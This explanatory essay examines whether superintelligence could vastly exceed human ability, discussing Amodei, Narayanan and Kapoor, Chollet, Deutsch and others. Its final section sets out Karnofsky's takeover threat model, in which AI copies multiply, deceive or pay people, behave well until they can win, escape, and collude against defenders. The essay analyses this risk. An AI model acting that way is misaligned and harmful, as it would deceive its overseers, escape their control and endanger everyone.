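People also still do much of the work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely by itself. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

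Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be uneven. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and Cunningham and colleagues think runaway improvement is more likely in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than in work that is harder to check. AI could then be enormously better than people at proving theorems and optimising code but only somewhat better, or no better, at running a hospital. The vast-gap view depends on the gains spreading from the first kind of work to the second. Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen, for instance if a system built to improve benchmark scores discovered a way to learn from far fewer examples.

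## The view that the world will limit what superior ability can do

AI could become far better than people at almost every kind of thinking and still change the world fairly slowly, because most projects need more than thought. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known case for this in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He doesn't think it would transform the world in seconds or days, because it would still have to build hardware and wait for experiments. But he also rejects the idea that it would add little, since he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very clever people would speed up progress.

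Amodei guesses that such a system would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, which would end most diseases. That is still a modest speedup for so much ability. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do the work of ten million outstanding scientists, but he expects them to make biology advance only about ten times faster.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

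In economics, the marginal return to an input is the extra output from one more unit of it when everything else stays the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei suggests asking the same question about intelligence, which means asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

The answer depends on what else the task needs, and he lists five possible limits. Some physical processes take a fixed time, so cells need days to grow however clever the biologist is. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic for anybody to predict far ahead. Laws, habits and governments hold back inventions that work, as he thinks they did with nuclear power and supersonic flight. Finally, nothing can break the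 laws of physics.

Some of these shortages ease with time. A very able system could help build a bigger accelerator, or find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. Amodei therefore expects shortages of other inputs to limit what intelligence can achieve heavily at first and less later. In 2024 he also thought that recursive improvement, in which AI builds better AI, would probably happen but would matter less than people imagine, because the better AI would soon face the same shortages.

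Amodei also thinks that greater intelligence helps a lot with some tasks. He estimates that there is about one major discovery a year in biology, usually a new tool or technique, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in the field. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes. Amodei concludes that hundreds of such discoveries may already be possible for someone clever enough to make the connection.

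The CRISPR example benefits from hindsight. In the 1980s CRISPR was one curiosity among thousands, and nobody counts the equally promising ones that led nowhere. Biologists also learned much else in those 25 years, and some of it may have been necessary. A cleverer scientist might have saved ten of those years, or only two.

### The bottleneck calculation

Suppose a drug project takes ten years. People spend eight of them on reading, planning, design and analysis, and two on waiting for cells to grow and animals to respond. An AI system that does the first part a hundred times faster cuts eight years to about a month. The project then takes 2.08 years, so it is about 4.8 times faster. If the system did its part instantly, the project would still take two years and could never be more than five times faster. In general, if a share *f* of the work can't go any faster and the rest goes *n* times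 faster, the whole speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{f + (1-f)/n}$$

The first tenfold gain in thinking speed makes this project 3.6 times faster. The next tenfold gain only raises that to 4.8, and no further gains can raise it above 5.

The usual reply is that a better thinker needs fewer experiments, so *f* shrinks. Amodei accepts this, and notes that an AI system might learn more from the first round of experiments and use the second to settle the key questions. If the drug project needs only half as much waiting, it takes 1.08 years and is 9.3 times faster. The gain can be larger if the experiments don't depend on each other. Eight three-month experiments take two years one after another but only three months side by side, which would cut the whole project to four months and make it 30 times faster. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, extra laboratories don't help. The limit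 therefore depends on how many rounds of experiments must be done in sequence, and the share of time that today's scientists spend waiting is a poor guide to it.

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one year, even though the first is at least as fast on average. His reason is that many projects can run at once, but experiments and hardware design involve unavoidable delays. A year may be too short to complete the necessary rounds of work.

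The simple formula also assumes that thinking can never replace waiting. Economists use a more flexible version for inputs that can partly replace each other:

$$S = \left[f + (1-f)\,n^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here *n* is the increase in thinking, everything else stays fixed, and *ρ* (rho) measures how easily thinking substitutes for the rest. When *ρ* = −1, this formula is the same as the first. As *ρ* approaches 0, the result approaches *n* to the power 1 − *f*, which has no upper limit. The table keeps *f* at one fifth.

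| Substitution | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (*ρ* = −1) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| Moderate (*ρ* = −0.5) | 4.9 | 12.8 | 25 |
| Easier (*ρ* = 0) | 6.3 | 39.8 | None |

A small change in *ρ* matters more than a tenfold change in ability. *ρ* is also hard to estimate in advance, because people may not have thought of the best substitutes yet. It probably rises with the time allowed, since a laboratory that can't avoid animal tests this year may have a replacement for them in ten years.

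Better thinking could speed up clinical trials, but only to a point. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation. Part of the reason is that most drugs barely work. Suppose half of patients recover without treatment. Researchers need about 1,600 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a drug that raises recovery to 55%, but only about 20 if the drug raises it to 90%. A better drug would need a much smaller trial, though patients would take just as long to recover or relapse.

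Amodei also expects AI simulation to replace some of the slow steps. This works only if somebody already understands the system well enough to simulate it. Genewein and colleagues say organisms, economies, societies and the weather may be too complex to simulate, in which case the experiment has to run in real time. Reginald Raye, in the blog essay *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, adds that no amount of observational data can distinguish between some causal explanations. If coffee drinkers live longer, for example, either coffee is good for them or healthy people drink more of it, and the direct way to find out is to assign coffee to some people and not to others.

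Ageing is the hardest case. Amodei thinks AI might double the human lifespan within the 5 to 10 years he discusses, but adds that nobody may know by then whether it has. Researchers would need a biological marker that reliably shows early on whether a treatment slows ageing, and validating the marker could itself take a long time.

### Chaos and long-range plans

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measurements a thousand times more precise would then extend the forecast by 20 days, and measurements a million times more precise would extend it by 40. In the real atmosphere the gains are smaller, because errors in small eddies double much faster and then spread to larger weather systems, so each improvement in fine detail adds less time than the one before. Meteorologists commonly put the limit for day-to-day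 forecasts at about two weeks, and the best forecasts are already useful for roughly ten days. A superintelligent forecaster could therefore give a few more days' warning of a storm, but couldn't predict the weather for a particular day next year.

Neil Lawrence has argued that the same problem limits intelligence in general. In his view, past a certain point every prediction becomes too uncertain to be useful, and more computing power doesn't help. An agent needs useful predictions to choose well, so there is a limit to how intelligent anything can usefully be.

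Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) contains the most careful reply. Sotala agrees that prediction has limits, but argues that this doesn't show humans are near them. His main evidence comes from a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, with questions such as whether Russian forces would enter Kharkiv by a given date. The best participants, known as superforecasters, had no special expertise in most of the subjects but beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified material. They were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the other participants were 100 days ahead. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, they scored 0.25 in the first year, compared with 0.37 for the others.

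This shows that most people, including professionals, are well short of the limit when forecasting political events some months ahead. It doesn't show how much better than the superforecasters anyone could be, and it is little help in judging forecasts over longer periods. Sotala reports that in an earlier study, Tetlock found experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein think such forecasts are impossible. They ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would surely have been very different, but nobody could have predicted how.

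The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman apply this kind of reasoning to strategy. They argue that extra intelligence helps a lot with tasks that give results quickly, such as writing a program, but much less with plans that take years, because chance events disrupt even the best plan. On their view, an AI system would not beat human leaders in politics or business by thinking twenty moves ahead, as a chess program does. Leaders could also use AI for the short tasks and keep the long-range decisions themselves.

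The argument works well against the idea of a machine that plans the next thirty years in advance, but less well against one that acts, checks the result and adjusts. A sailor can cross an ocean without a forecast for the whole voyage. Small advantages also add up over many decisions. Kahneman and Klein class poker and warfare as highly uncertain activities in which the best moves still reliably improve the chances of success. A player who wins 52% of even-money rounds is ahead after 1,000 rounds nearly nine times in ten. But a war or the founding of a state may offer only a few big decisions, and luck can then easily outweigh a small advantage in each.

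A strategist also has to learn from experience, which requires feedback. Sotala cites research by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found real expertise among weather forecasters, accountants and chess masters but not among intelligence analysts, parole officers or stockbrokers. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, while intelligence analysts may never find out. An AI system would face the same lack of feedback, although it could study every past case at once, which no analyst can do.

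### Hard computations and physical bounds

Some problems are hard because the number of possible answers grows very quickly with the size of the problem. A delivery driver with 20 stops has about 60 million billion possible round trips, and adding one more stop multiplies that number by 20. Clever methods avoid checking every route, but in the hardest cases, the time needed by every known exact method still grows exponentially. If the time doubles with each extra stop, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more stops in the same time. Most computer scientists believe that no fast exact method exists for problems of this kind, though nobody has proved it. If intelligence depends on solving such problems, even enormous increases in computing power would bring small gains.

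The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that these results mostly concern worst cases and exact answers, which people rarely need. A driver is happy with a route 1% longer than the best one, and programs easily find such routes for thousands of stops. In one favourable case, researchers even found the provably shortest tour of 85,900 points. Genewein and colleagues note that approximate solutions often work well with far less computation than the worst case would need. Complexity also limits people, so it doesn't stop machines from getting far ahead of them. But the reply also weakens the vast-gap view, because if ordinary software already finds a route within 1% of the best, a superintelligence can save the driver at most that 1%.

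Complexity is a much firmer limit when an approximate answer is useless. A 128-bit encryption key has about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values, and a key that is 99% correct won't decrypt the data. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need around ten trillion years to try them all. If the cipher has no flaw, a more intelligent system won't find the key any sooner by searching, though it might find a careless employee who has written the key down.

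Genewein and colleagues, who call ASI "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", also list several physical limits. No signal travels faster than light, which takes at least 67 milliseconds to get halfway round the Earth. A mind spread across the planet could therefore exchange fewer than eight messages a second if each had to wait for an answer. Bremermann's limit caps computation at about 10<sup>50</sup> bits per second per kilogram of matter. The Bekenstein bound caps the information that a region of a given size and energy can hold. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at room temperature.

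Today's machines are a long way from these limits. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, draws 700 watts and performs about 10<sup>15</sup> sixteen-bit operations a second. Each operation therefore uses about 240 million times the theoretical minimum energy for erasing one bit. Even if an operation had to erase a thousand bits, chips could become about 240,000 times more efficient before they reached Landauer's limit. Heat or manufacturing defects may stop engineers much sooner. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has tried to estimate the effective limits and also thinks that AI could improve by many orders of magnitude before it reaches them. But these are gains in effective computing power, and if Thorstad is right that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power, they would bring a smaller gain in ability.

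Genewein and colleagues add that manipulating matter takes time and energy, that some arrangements of matter may be impossible to build, and that measurements are never perfectly precise. There are also logical limits on both people and machines, including the one that prevents any computer from running AIXI. But Genewein and colleagues admit that it is still hard to predict whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate. The proven limits are too general to answer these questions, which depend on practical obstacles that no theorem covers.

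### Limits on ability and limits on its effects

The bounds from physics, complexity and logic limit ability itself, because no system could exceed them, whatever its design. Chaos limits forecasting in particular, and people are already near the limit for weather. A lack of data also limits what anyone can work out, but only until someone collects more. Slow experiments, construction, laws and habits don't reduce a system's ability, but they delay what it can achieve.

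Most of Amodei's argument is about delay, so it doesn't contradict the claim that AI will become vastly more capable than humanity. A system that was millions of times better at thinking might still need several years to cure cancer. To show that the gap in ability will stay small, one would have to show that ability is capped near the human level in most kinds of work. Weather forecasting is a good example of such a cap, but it is only one task.

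The delays also protect people less than the list suggests. Amodei counts laws and social constraints among the limits, but he is assuming an AI system that respects them, and he says that a system that did not would be a different subject. A cyberattack also isn't slowed by cell growth or regulatory approval, because it runs at the speed of computers and the attacker has already decided to ignore the law.

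Amodei's 2026 essays give more prominence to the power that superior intelligence could bring. *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January, repeats that the physical world may slow powerful AI down. But it also says that a "country of geniuses" would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, since it could control existing machines and speed up the development of robots. On jobs, Amodei writes that slow adoption would "merely buy us time". *Policy on the AI Exponential* refers to "enormous returns to intelligence in terms of power in the world", which is a very different emphasis from that of his 2024 essay.

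His forecast for medicine has hardly changed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, he still expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, although he thinks AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer. This is consistent with the view that experiments and trials limit how fast medicine can advance. In February he told an interviewer that he was confident the country of geniuses was achievable soon but less certain when the economic returns would follow. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was spending more carefully than its rivals for that reason.

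His view has changed most on recursive improvement, which he played down in 2024. By September 2026 he feared that within 6 to 12 months a badly behaved swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, he proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

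## The view that superintelligence is the wrong concept

Amodei and the defenders of the vast-gap view disagree about how quickly superior intelligence would change the world, but they all assume that a machine could be vastly more intelligent than people. Other writers reject that starting point, for different reasons. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the quantity that matters is power, which people have always gained by using tools, and they regard AI as another tool. Several AI researchers say that mental ability has no single scale on which a machine could be far ahead. The physicist David Deutsch argues that people can already understand anything that any mind could. These writers also disagree with one another. Deutsch thinks human intelligence is completely general, for example, while some critics of the single scale think it isn't general at all.

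### People who use AI as the comparison group

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology. They use "normal" to describe even important technologies such as electricity and the internet, and they accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. But in a September 2025 post on their newsletter of the same name, they describe superintelligence as "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined".

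People today have nearly the same brains and bodies as their distant ancestors, but knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that modern humans are therefore, in a sense, already superintelligent compared with people who had no technology. If human ability grows through tools, and AI is a tool, they see little point in comparing AI with people who don't have it. They compare it instead with people who use it, and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people.

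Yudkowsky gives an example that fits this history well in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He imagines showing somebody in 1517 the design of an air conditioner. That person couldn't tell that it would cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. People learned this by 2017 without any important change in the human brain. But Yudkowsky adds that a similar and much larger gap separates people from chimpanzees, and tools don't close that one. A chimpanzee with a factory and a shelf of manuals still can't make an air conditioner. Tools have made minds much more capable only when those minds could already use them, so the history doesn't show that differences between minds are unimportant.

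Narayanan and Kapoor admit that chess doesn't fit their view. A person who teams up with a chess program can hardly do better than play the program's moves. They attribute this to human slowness, and think that few real tasks depend on fast calculation. When a task does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part while people keep control of the whole system.

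They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The trained people may work in teams and use simple automated tools. The condition about self-interest makes the persuasion prediction harder to test. In some existing experiments, participants only had to say whether they believed a claim. In others, they only had to give up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without any persuasion.

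The prediction depends on what Narayanan and Kapoor call irreducible error, the error that remains however good the forecaster is. Suppose that, on all the evidence anybody could have beforehand, a government has a probability *p* of falling this year, and a forecaster announces a probability *q*. On the scale from Tetlock's tournament, where lower scores are better, the forecaster's expected score is

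$$2p(1-p) + 2(q-p)^2$$

If *p* is 70%, the first term is 0.42, and no forecaster can reduce it. Someone who says 60% can expect to score 0.44, so a perfect forecaster would beat them by only 0.02. If good human teams usually come this close to *p*, a superintelligence could do only very slightly better.

Scott Alexander and his colleagues, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (July 2025). They agree that some forecasting error is irreducible but see no reason why people should already have reached the limit. In 1980 the best-known forecasters were professional pundits. Tetlock's superforecasters then did better, and later the forecasting site Metaculus found better ways to combine many people's estimates. At each stage, people could have mistaken the current best for the best possible. A reader pointed out in the comments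 that athletes also keep breaking records, but by ever smaller margins, as one would expect near a limit. Alexander and his colleagues concede in a footnote that forecasting might be at its limit now.

Alexander had argued that evolution had no reason to make people perfect forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he was attacking a claim they never made, because they don't think biology sets the level of human ability. They also don't think the limit is fixed, since better polls make better forecasts possible. They argue that forecasting, unlike chess, takes little computation, so a trained team with simple tools can get almost everything out of the available evidence. This is clearer than the original claim, but it leaves open whether an AI system could find evidence in the public record that a trained team would overlook. We can't use the formula to find out, because nobody can observe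 *p* directly.

### When people stop contributing

Anyone who has an AI system can copy its answers, so a person with the system never has to do worse than the system alone. The claim that AI won't surpass people who use AI is therefore true however capable AI becomes. It holds even for a ten-year-old, who could beat the world chess champion by playing a program's moves. The claim is informative about people only if it requires them to improve the result, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that people barely do so in chess. The prediction about forecasting and persuasion avoids this problem because it limits people to simple tools, but it covers just two tasks.

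A post on the EA Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, cites an interview in which Narayanan foresees AI systems that chief executives could consult like oracles, leaving most or all of a company's big decisions to them. An executive who approved every recommendation would add no judgement, but she would still have the legal authority to refuse one or switch the system off. She would be like the restaurant owner who can't cook. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power therefore still holds, because a system could make every good decision in a company and have no power over it. But the distinction gives no reason to think that the executive's own judgement would be worth adding.

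The comparison with AI users also assumes that the AI is on their side. If a company's most capable system turned against it, the staff would have to rely on other systems. Alexander and his colleagues argue that this defence fails if those systems also have their own aims, since the attacker's and defender's AI could make a deal. In a conflict, the right comparison group is people with the best AI they can trust, which may be far less capable than the best AI there is.

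Narayanan and Kapoor would try to prevent that situation. They describe a chain in which rising capability gives AI systems more power, and more power leads to a loss of human control. They want to keep capable systems from getting that power, through audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and limits on each system's access to what its task requires. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a very capable system will get power, so they concentrate on giving it the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to have decades to work this out, because businesses adopt new technology slowly. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

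Alexander and his colleagues think the boldest users will determine how fast AI is adopted. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without waiting for their hospitals to adopt anything. They worry most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* adds that a slow start doesn't make a technology normal. Dropping the word "superintelligence" seems unlikely to help settle any of this, because both sides would still disagree about how fast people will hand decisions to AI and how well they can limit what it does with them.

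### No single scale

The economist Robin Hanson mocked the idea of an intelligence explosion in "The Betterness Explosion", a 2011 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. People improve their tea, cars and marriages in thousands of separate ways, and nobody expects to discover a general theory of betterness that would improve them all at once. Hanson thinks "intelligence" is a similar word, covering many mental skills that people improve one at a time. In the comments, he allowed that theories of betterness "can exist, but are unlikely to add great power".

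One commenter there replied that nobody needs a theory. If a mind is a computer program, its developers can add artificial neurons, see whether it gets through mazes faster, and keep the changes that work. AI has since developed in roughly this way. Alexander argues in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that more computing power and training data have improved a wide range of skills together. GPT-4 beat GPT-3 at both the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, although OpenAI had not worked out a separate theory of either skill. This is good evidence against Hanson, because it shows that many mental skills have a common input.

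Alexander also defends the word by comparing it with "strength". Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother at lifting, boxing and gripping. "Strength" is a useful word because these abilities usually go together, even if nobody can say whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger. Mental abilities go together about as closely. The correlation between verbal and mathematical SAT scores is 0.72, while the correlation between the grip strength of a person's two hands is 0.76.

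A correlation of 0.72 means that one score accounts for only about half the variation in the other, and it was measured in people, who all have the same kind of brain. An AI system's skills may be much more uneven than a person's. OpenAI's agents, for example, were far better at monitoring training runs than at another kind of engineering. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* concludes that an AI system's blunders on easy tasks don't by themselves show that it lacks outstanding general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high IQ score doesn't show that an AI system would be good at anything else.

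François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, has a different objection. In "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion" (2017), he argues that intelligence depends on its situation. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes his summary, in which the brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Chollet thinks most human intelligence is in civilisation rather than in individual brains, and that people's surroundings now limit them more than their brains do. He also says that every intelligence is specialised. An octopus's intelligence suits the life of an octopus, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days.

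Chollet supports this with the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method beats chance on average across all possible problems. For example, three coin flips have eight possible outcomes, and any rule for guessing the third flip from the first two is right in exactly four of them. If all eight are equally likely, the first two flips give no information about the third.

Yudkowsky's reply is that the real world has patterns, and some methods can use more of them than others. Take a bent coin that lands heads 73% of the time. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance does perfectly with this coin but badly with others. A rule that the mathematician Laplace made famous starts with no opinion and, after *M* heads and *N* tails, gives the next head a probability of

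$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives a probability of five sixths that the next flip will be heads. With the 73% coin, it is nearly as good as the specialised rule after a couple of hundred flips, and it also works for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. But if heads and tails strictly alternate, Laplace's rule keeps giving a probability close to a half, while a person soon spots the pattern. Each method works for more kinds of coin than the one before, so the theorem doesn't rule out general ability in a world with patterns, though it does explain why the specialised rule is still slightly better for the one coin it fits.

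The octopus example is less of a problem than it looks, because, as Yudkowsky points out, people have walked on the Moon, which no octopus could do, and could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a control desk. He answers the point about civilisation with the game of Go. Human players built up their knowledge over many generations, but in 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and far surpassed them after three days of playing against itself. A machine can therefore sometimes do without the culture that people depend on. However, AlphaGo Zero could practise on a perfect copy of its environment, because the rules of Go fit into a short program. Nobody has a program like that for a human body or an economy, so this part of Chollet's objection holds for most of science. A system would have to learn from real events as they happen, or from what people have already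 written down.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) takes the argument about specialisation further. The paper, co-written by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that people feel general only because they can't notice what they are unable to do. Walking feels easier than chess because evolution prepared people to walk. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, but the paper says he is good only by human standards, since it isn't difficult to write a program that plays far better.

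They propose replacing AGI as a goal with what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system qualifies if it can learn to outdo people at anything important they do, and can also do useful things they can't. They would score a system by how fast it learns a new task, which is easier to measure than its performance on an endless list of tasks.

The proposal changes less than its title suggests. "Anything important" is very close to Bostrom's "virtually all domains of interest", so the proposal drops the claim to generality but keeps the requirement of superhuman performance. It doesn't specify how far ahead of people a system has to be.

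They argue for specialists on the grounds that resources are limited, so a system that divides its resources among more tasks has less for each one. That is a sound reason to expect a specialist to outperform a generalist with the same resources, but AI systems don't have to share the limits of a human brain. A general system with a million times as much computing power as a person might be worse than a specialised machine in every field and still be better than every person in every field. A company could also own a specialised system for each important task, and the collection would be superintelligent under Bostrom's definition even if no single system in it was.

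### Ahead on every scale

Alexander and his colleagues answer all of these objections by citing a 2017 parody in which Garfinkel and colleagues pretend to prove that no machine can ever be larger than a human. Garfinkel and colleagues argue that size has no single scale, since a snake 40 feet long and 6 inches wide is larger than a person by one measure and smaller by another. They also parody the argument about tools, noting that a person standing on a train is taller than the train. But a jumbo jet is obviously larger than a person. In the same way, Alexander and his colleagues say, nobody can tell whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew.

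There is a simple piece of mathematics behind the joke. Let *a<sub>i</sub>* be a machine's score at skill *i* and *b<sub>i</sub>* the best human score. To combine the scores, somebody has to choose a weight *w<sub>i</sub>* for each skill, and people will disagree about the weights. But if the machine is ahead at every skill, then

$$\sum_i w_i a_i > \sum_i w_i b_i$$

for any weights that are all positive. People who can't agree on a scale can still agree on which of the two is ahead.

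How far a machine is ahead of people is a matter of opinion, because it depends on how much weight each skill gets. Suppose there are only two skills, proving theorems and running a hospital, and people score 10 at both. A machine scores 1,000 at theorems and 12 at hospitals. With equal weights, its average is 506, about 51 times the human score. If theorems get only 1% of the weight, its average is about 22, just over twice the human score. A patient who cares only about hospitals would call it 20% better than people. If its hospital score were 8, that patient would be right to say that people were still ahead.

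Part of the objection to a single scale still holds. "Vastly more intelligent" is ambiguous unless the machine is far ahead even at its weakest important skill, though this doesn't refute the claim that AI will surpass people. Supporters of the vast-gap view often cite chess, Go and mathematics, where machines do best, but their claim depends at least as much on the skills where machines do worst. A vast margin is impossible in any skill where people are already near the limit.

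### Deutsch on what people can understand

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, argues from the opposite premise to Goldfeder and colleagues. He starts from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that a single machine can run any program if it has enough time and memory. A new computer is faster than an old one, but with enough time and memory the old one can compute anything the new one can.

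Deutsch thinks people have a similar kind of universality. They can create and understand explanations of things that made no difference to their ancestors' survival, such as the insides of stars. He thinks a person with enough time and memory could understand anything that has an explanation. A machine might think faster or remember more, but people can make up for that by using computers. On this view, no being could be as far above people as people are above chimpanzees, because people already have universality, which chimpanzees lack, and nothing can be more than universal.

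This answers the chimpanzee comparison better than the observation that culture made people powerful, because it gives a reason why there should be no second threshold. But Deutsch's claim about understanding is a conjecture, unlike Turing's theorem about computation. A clerk with a pencil could in principle carry out any program one step at a time without understanding what it was for. At one operation a second, he would need about 32 million years to do what Nvidia's H100 chip does in one second.

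Deutsch distinguishes understanding from calculation. A good explanation is usually far shorter than the calculations it replaces, so a student can understand why planets move in ellipses without working out where they will be each night. His argument is therefore most reassuring where a short explanation exists, but some truths may not have one. In 2016 three computer scientists proved that nobody can colour all the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 red or blue without giving the same colour to three numbers that fit *a*<sup>2</sup> + *b*<sup>2</sup> = *c*<sup>2</sup>. The proof took up 200 terabytes. A person reading 20 characters a second without a break would need more than 300,000 years to finish it. Somebody may find a shorter proof, but there might not be one.

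Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have also said that the brain can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have so little of these that they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but most possible problems are random puzzles nobody would want to solve. The shortage of time matters more when people compete with the machine. If a system does a year's worth of human thinking every hour, its opponents may be able to understand each of its moves after a year's study, but by then it will have made thousands more. In Bostrom's terms, Deutsch's argument counts against quality superintelligence but not against speed or collective superintelligence.

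When people have time to learn, Deutsch's argument still has some force. The person from 1517 couldn't have recognised the air conditioner, but a patient teacher could have explained it to them in an afternoon. If he is right, people could eventually follow any plan with a short enough explanation, as long as the machine explained it honestly.

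## The view that danger does not require a vast gap

AI systems might be able to overpower people without being much more intelligent, if enough systems worked together. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known case for this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everybody. He thinks a vastly superior intelligence could do this, but argues that less capable systems could too. On his view, AI could defeat people even if Deutsch is right that people can understand anything a machine can.

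### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Karnofsky imagines a company that has just built the first system able to do almost anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Once training ends, the company can use the same computers to run copies, and the number it could run for a year is

$$N = \frac{C}{c\,T}$$

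*C* is the number of calculations used in training, *c* is the number of calculations per second that one copy needs, and *T* is the number of seconds in a year, about 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup>. Karnofsky adapts estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to set *C* at 10<sup>30</sup> and *c* at 10<sup>14</sup>. That gives about 317 million copies, which is more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces and reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

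Both inputs are guesses. Some newer systems use a lot of computing power on each task, and one of OpenAI's early reasoning models cost about $3,000 a task in its most expensive setting. If each copy needed a thousand times as much computing power as Karnofsky assumed, the company could run only about 300,000 copies, roughly the staff of a very large corporation. But if effective computing power grew tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, that growth would offset the thousandfold increase in only three years.

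Karnofsky's argument depends on the copies multiplying quickly, but it doesn't assume that they think faster than people. Copies with the skills of well-paid programmers, scientists or traders could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one. He thinks the population could quickly reach billions, with an economy at least as large as the human one. Growth on this scale matters because even the United States, with about 340 million people and the world's strongest armed forces, could hardly conquer every other country at once.

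Karnofsky argues that AI systems could be dangerous even though they would have no bodies and people could switch off the computers that run them. He asks readers to imagine a population of skilled people on another planet, as large as ours and growing fast, trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. They could get people on Earth to help by paying, deceiving or threatening them, and they could operate machines remotely. He thinks AI systems could do the same, and that human allies could provide them with property and computers that nobody would think to switch off. He also expects people to give AI systems much of the control they would need by putting them into companies, vehicles and weapons, because doing so is profitable. The systems could behave well until they saw a chance of winning, as most rebels do, so he doubts that early warnings would be enough.

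He thinks keeping the number of copies small wouldn't remove the danger, because anyone with enough computing power, including a copy that got loose, could still make more. But having fewer copies would make an escape less likely. If each copy had an independent one-in-a-million chance of getting loose in a year, the chance that at least one did would be about 63% with a million copies and 0.1% with a thousand. Copies of one program aren't really independent, though, since whatever leads one to escape may lead the rest to try.

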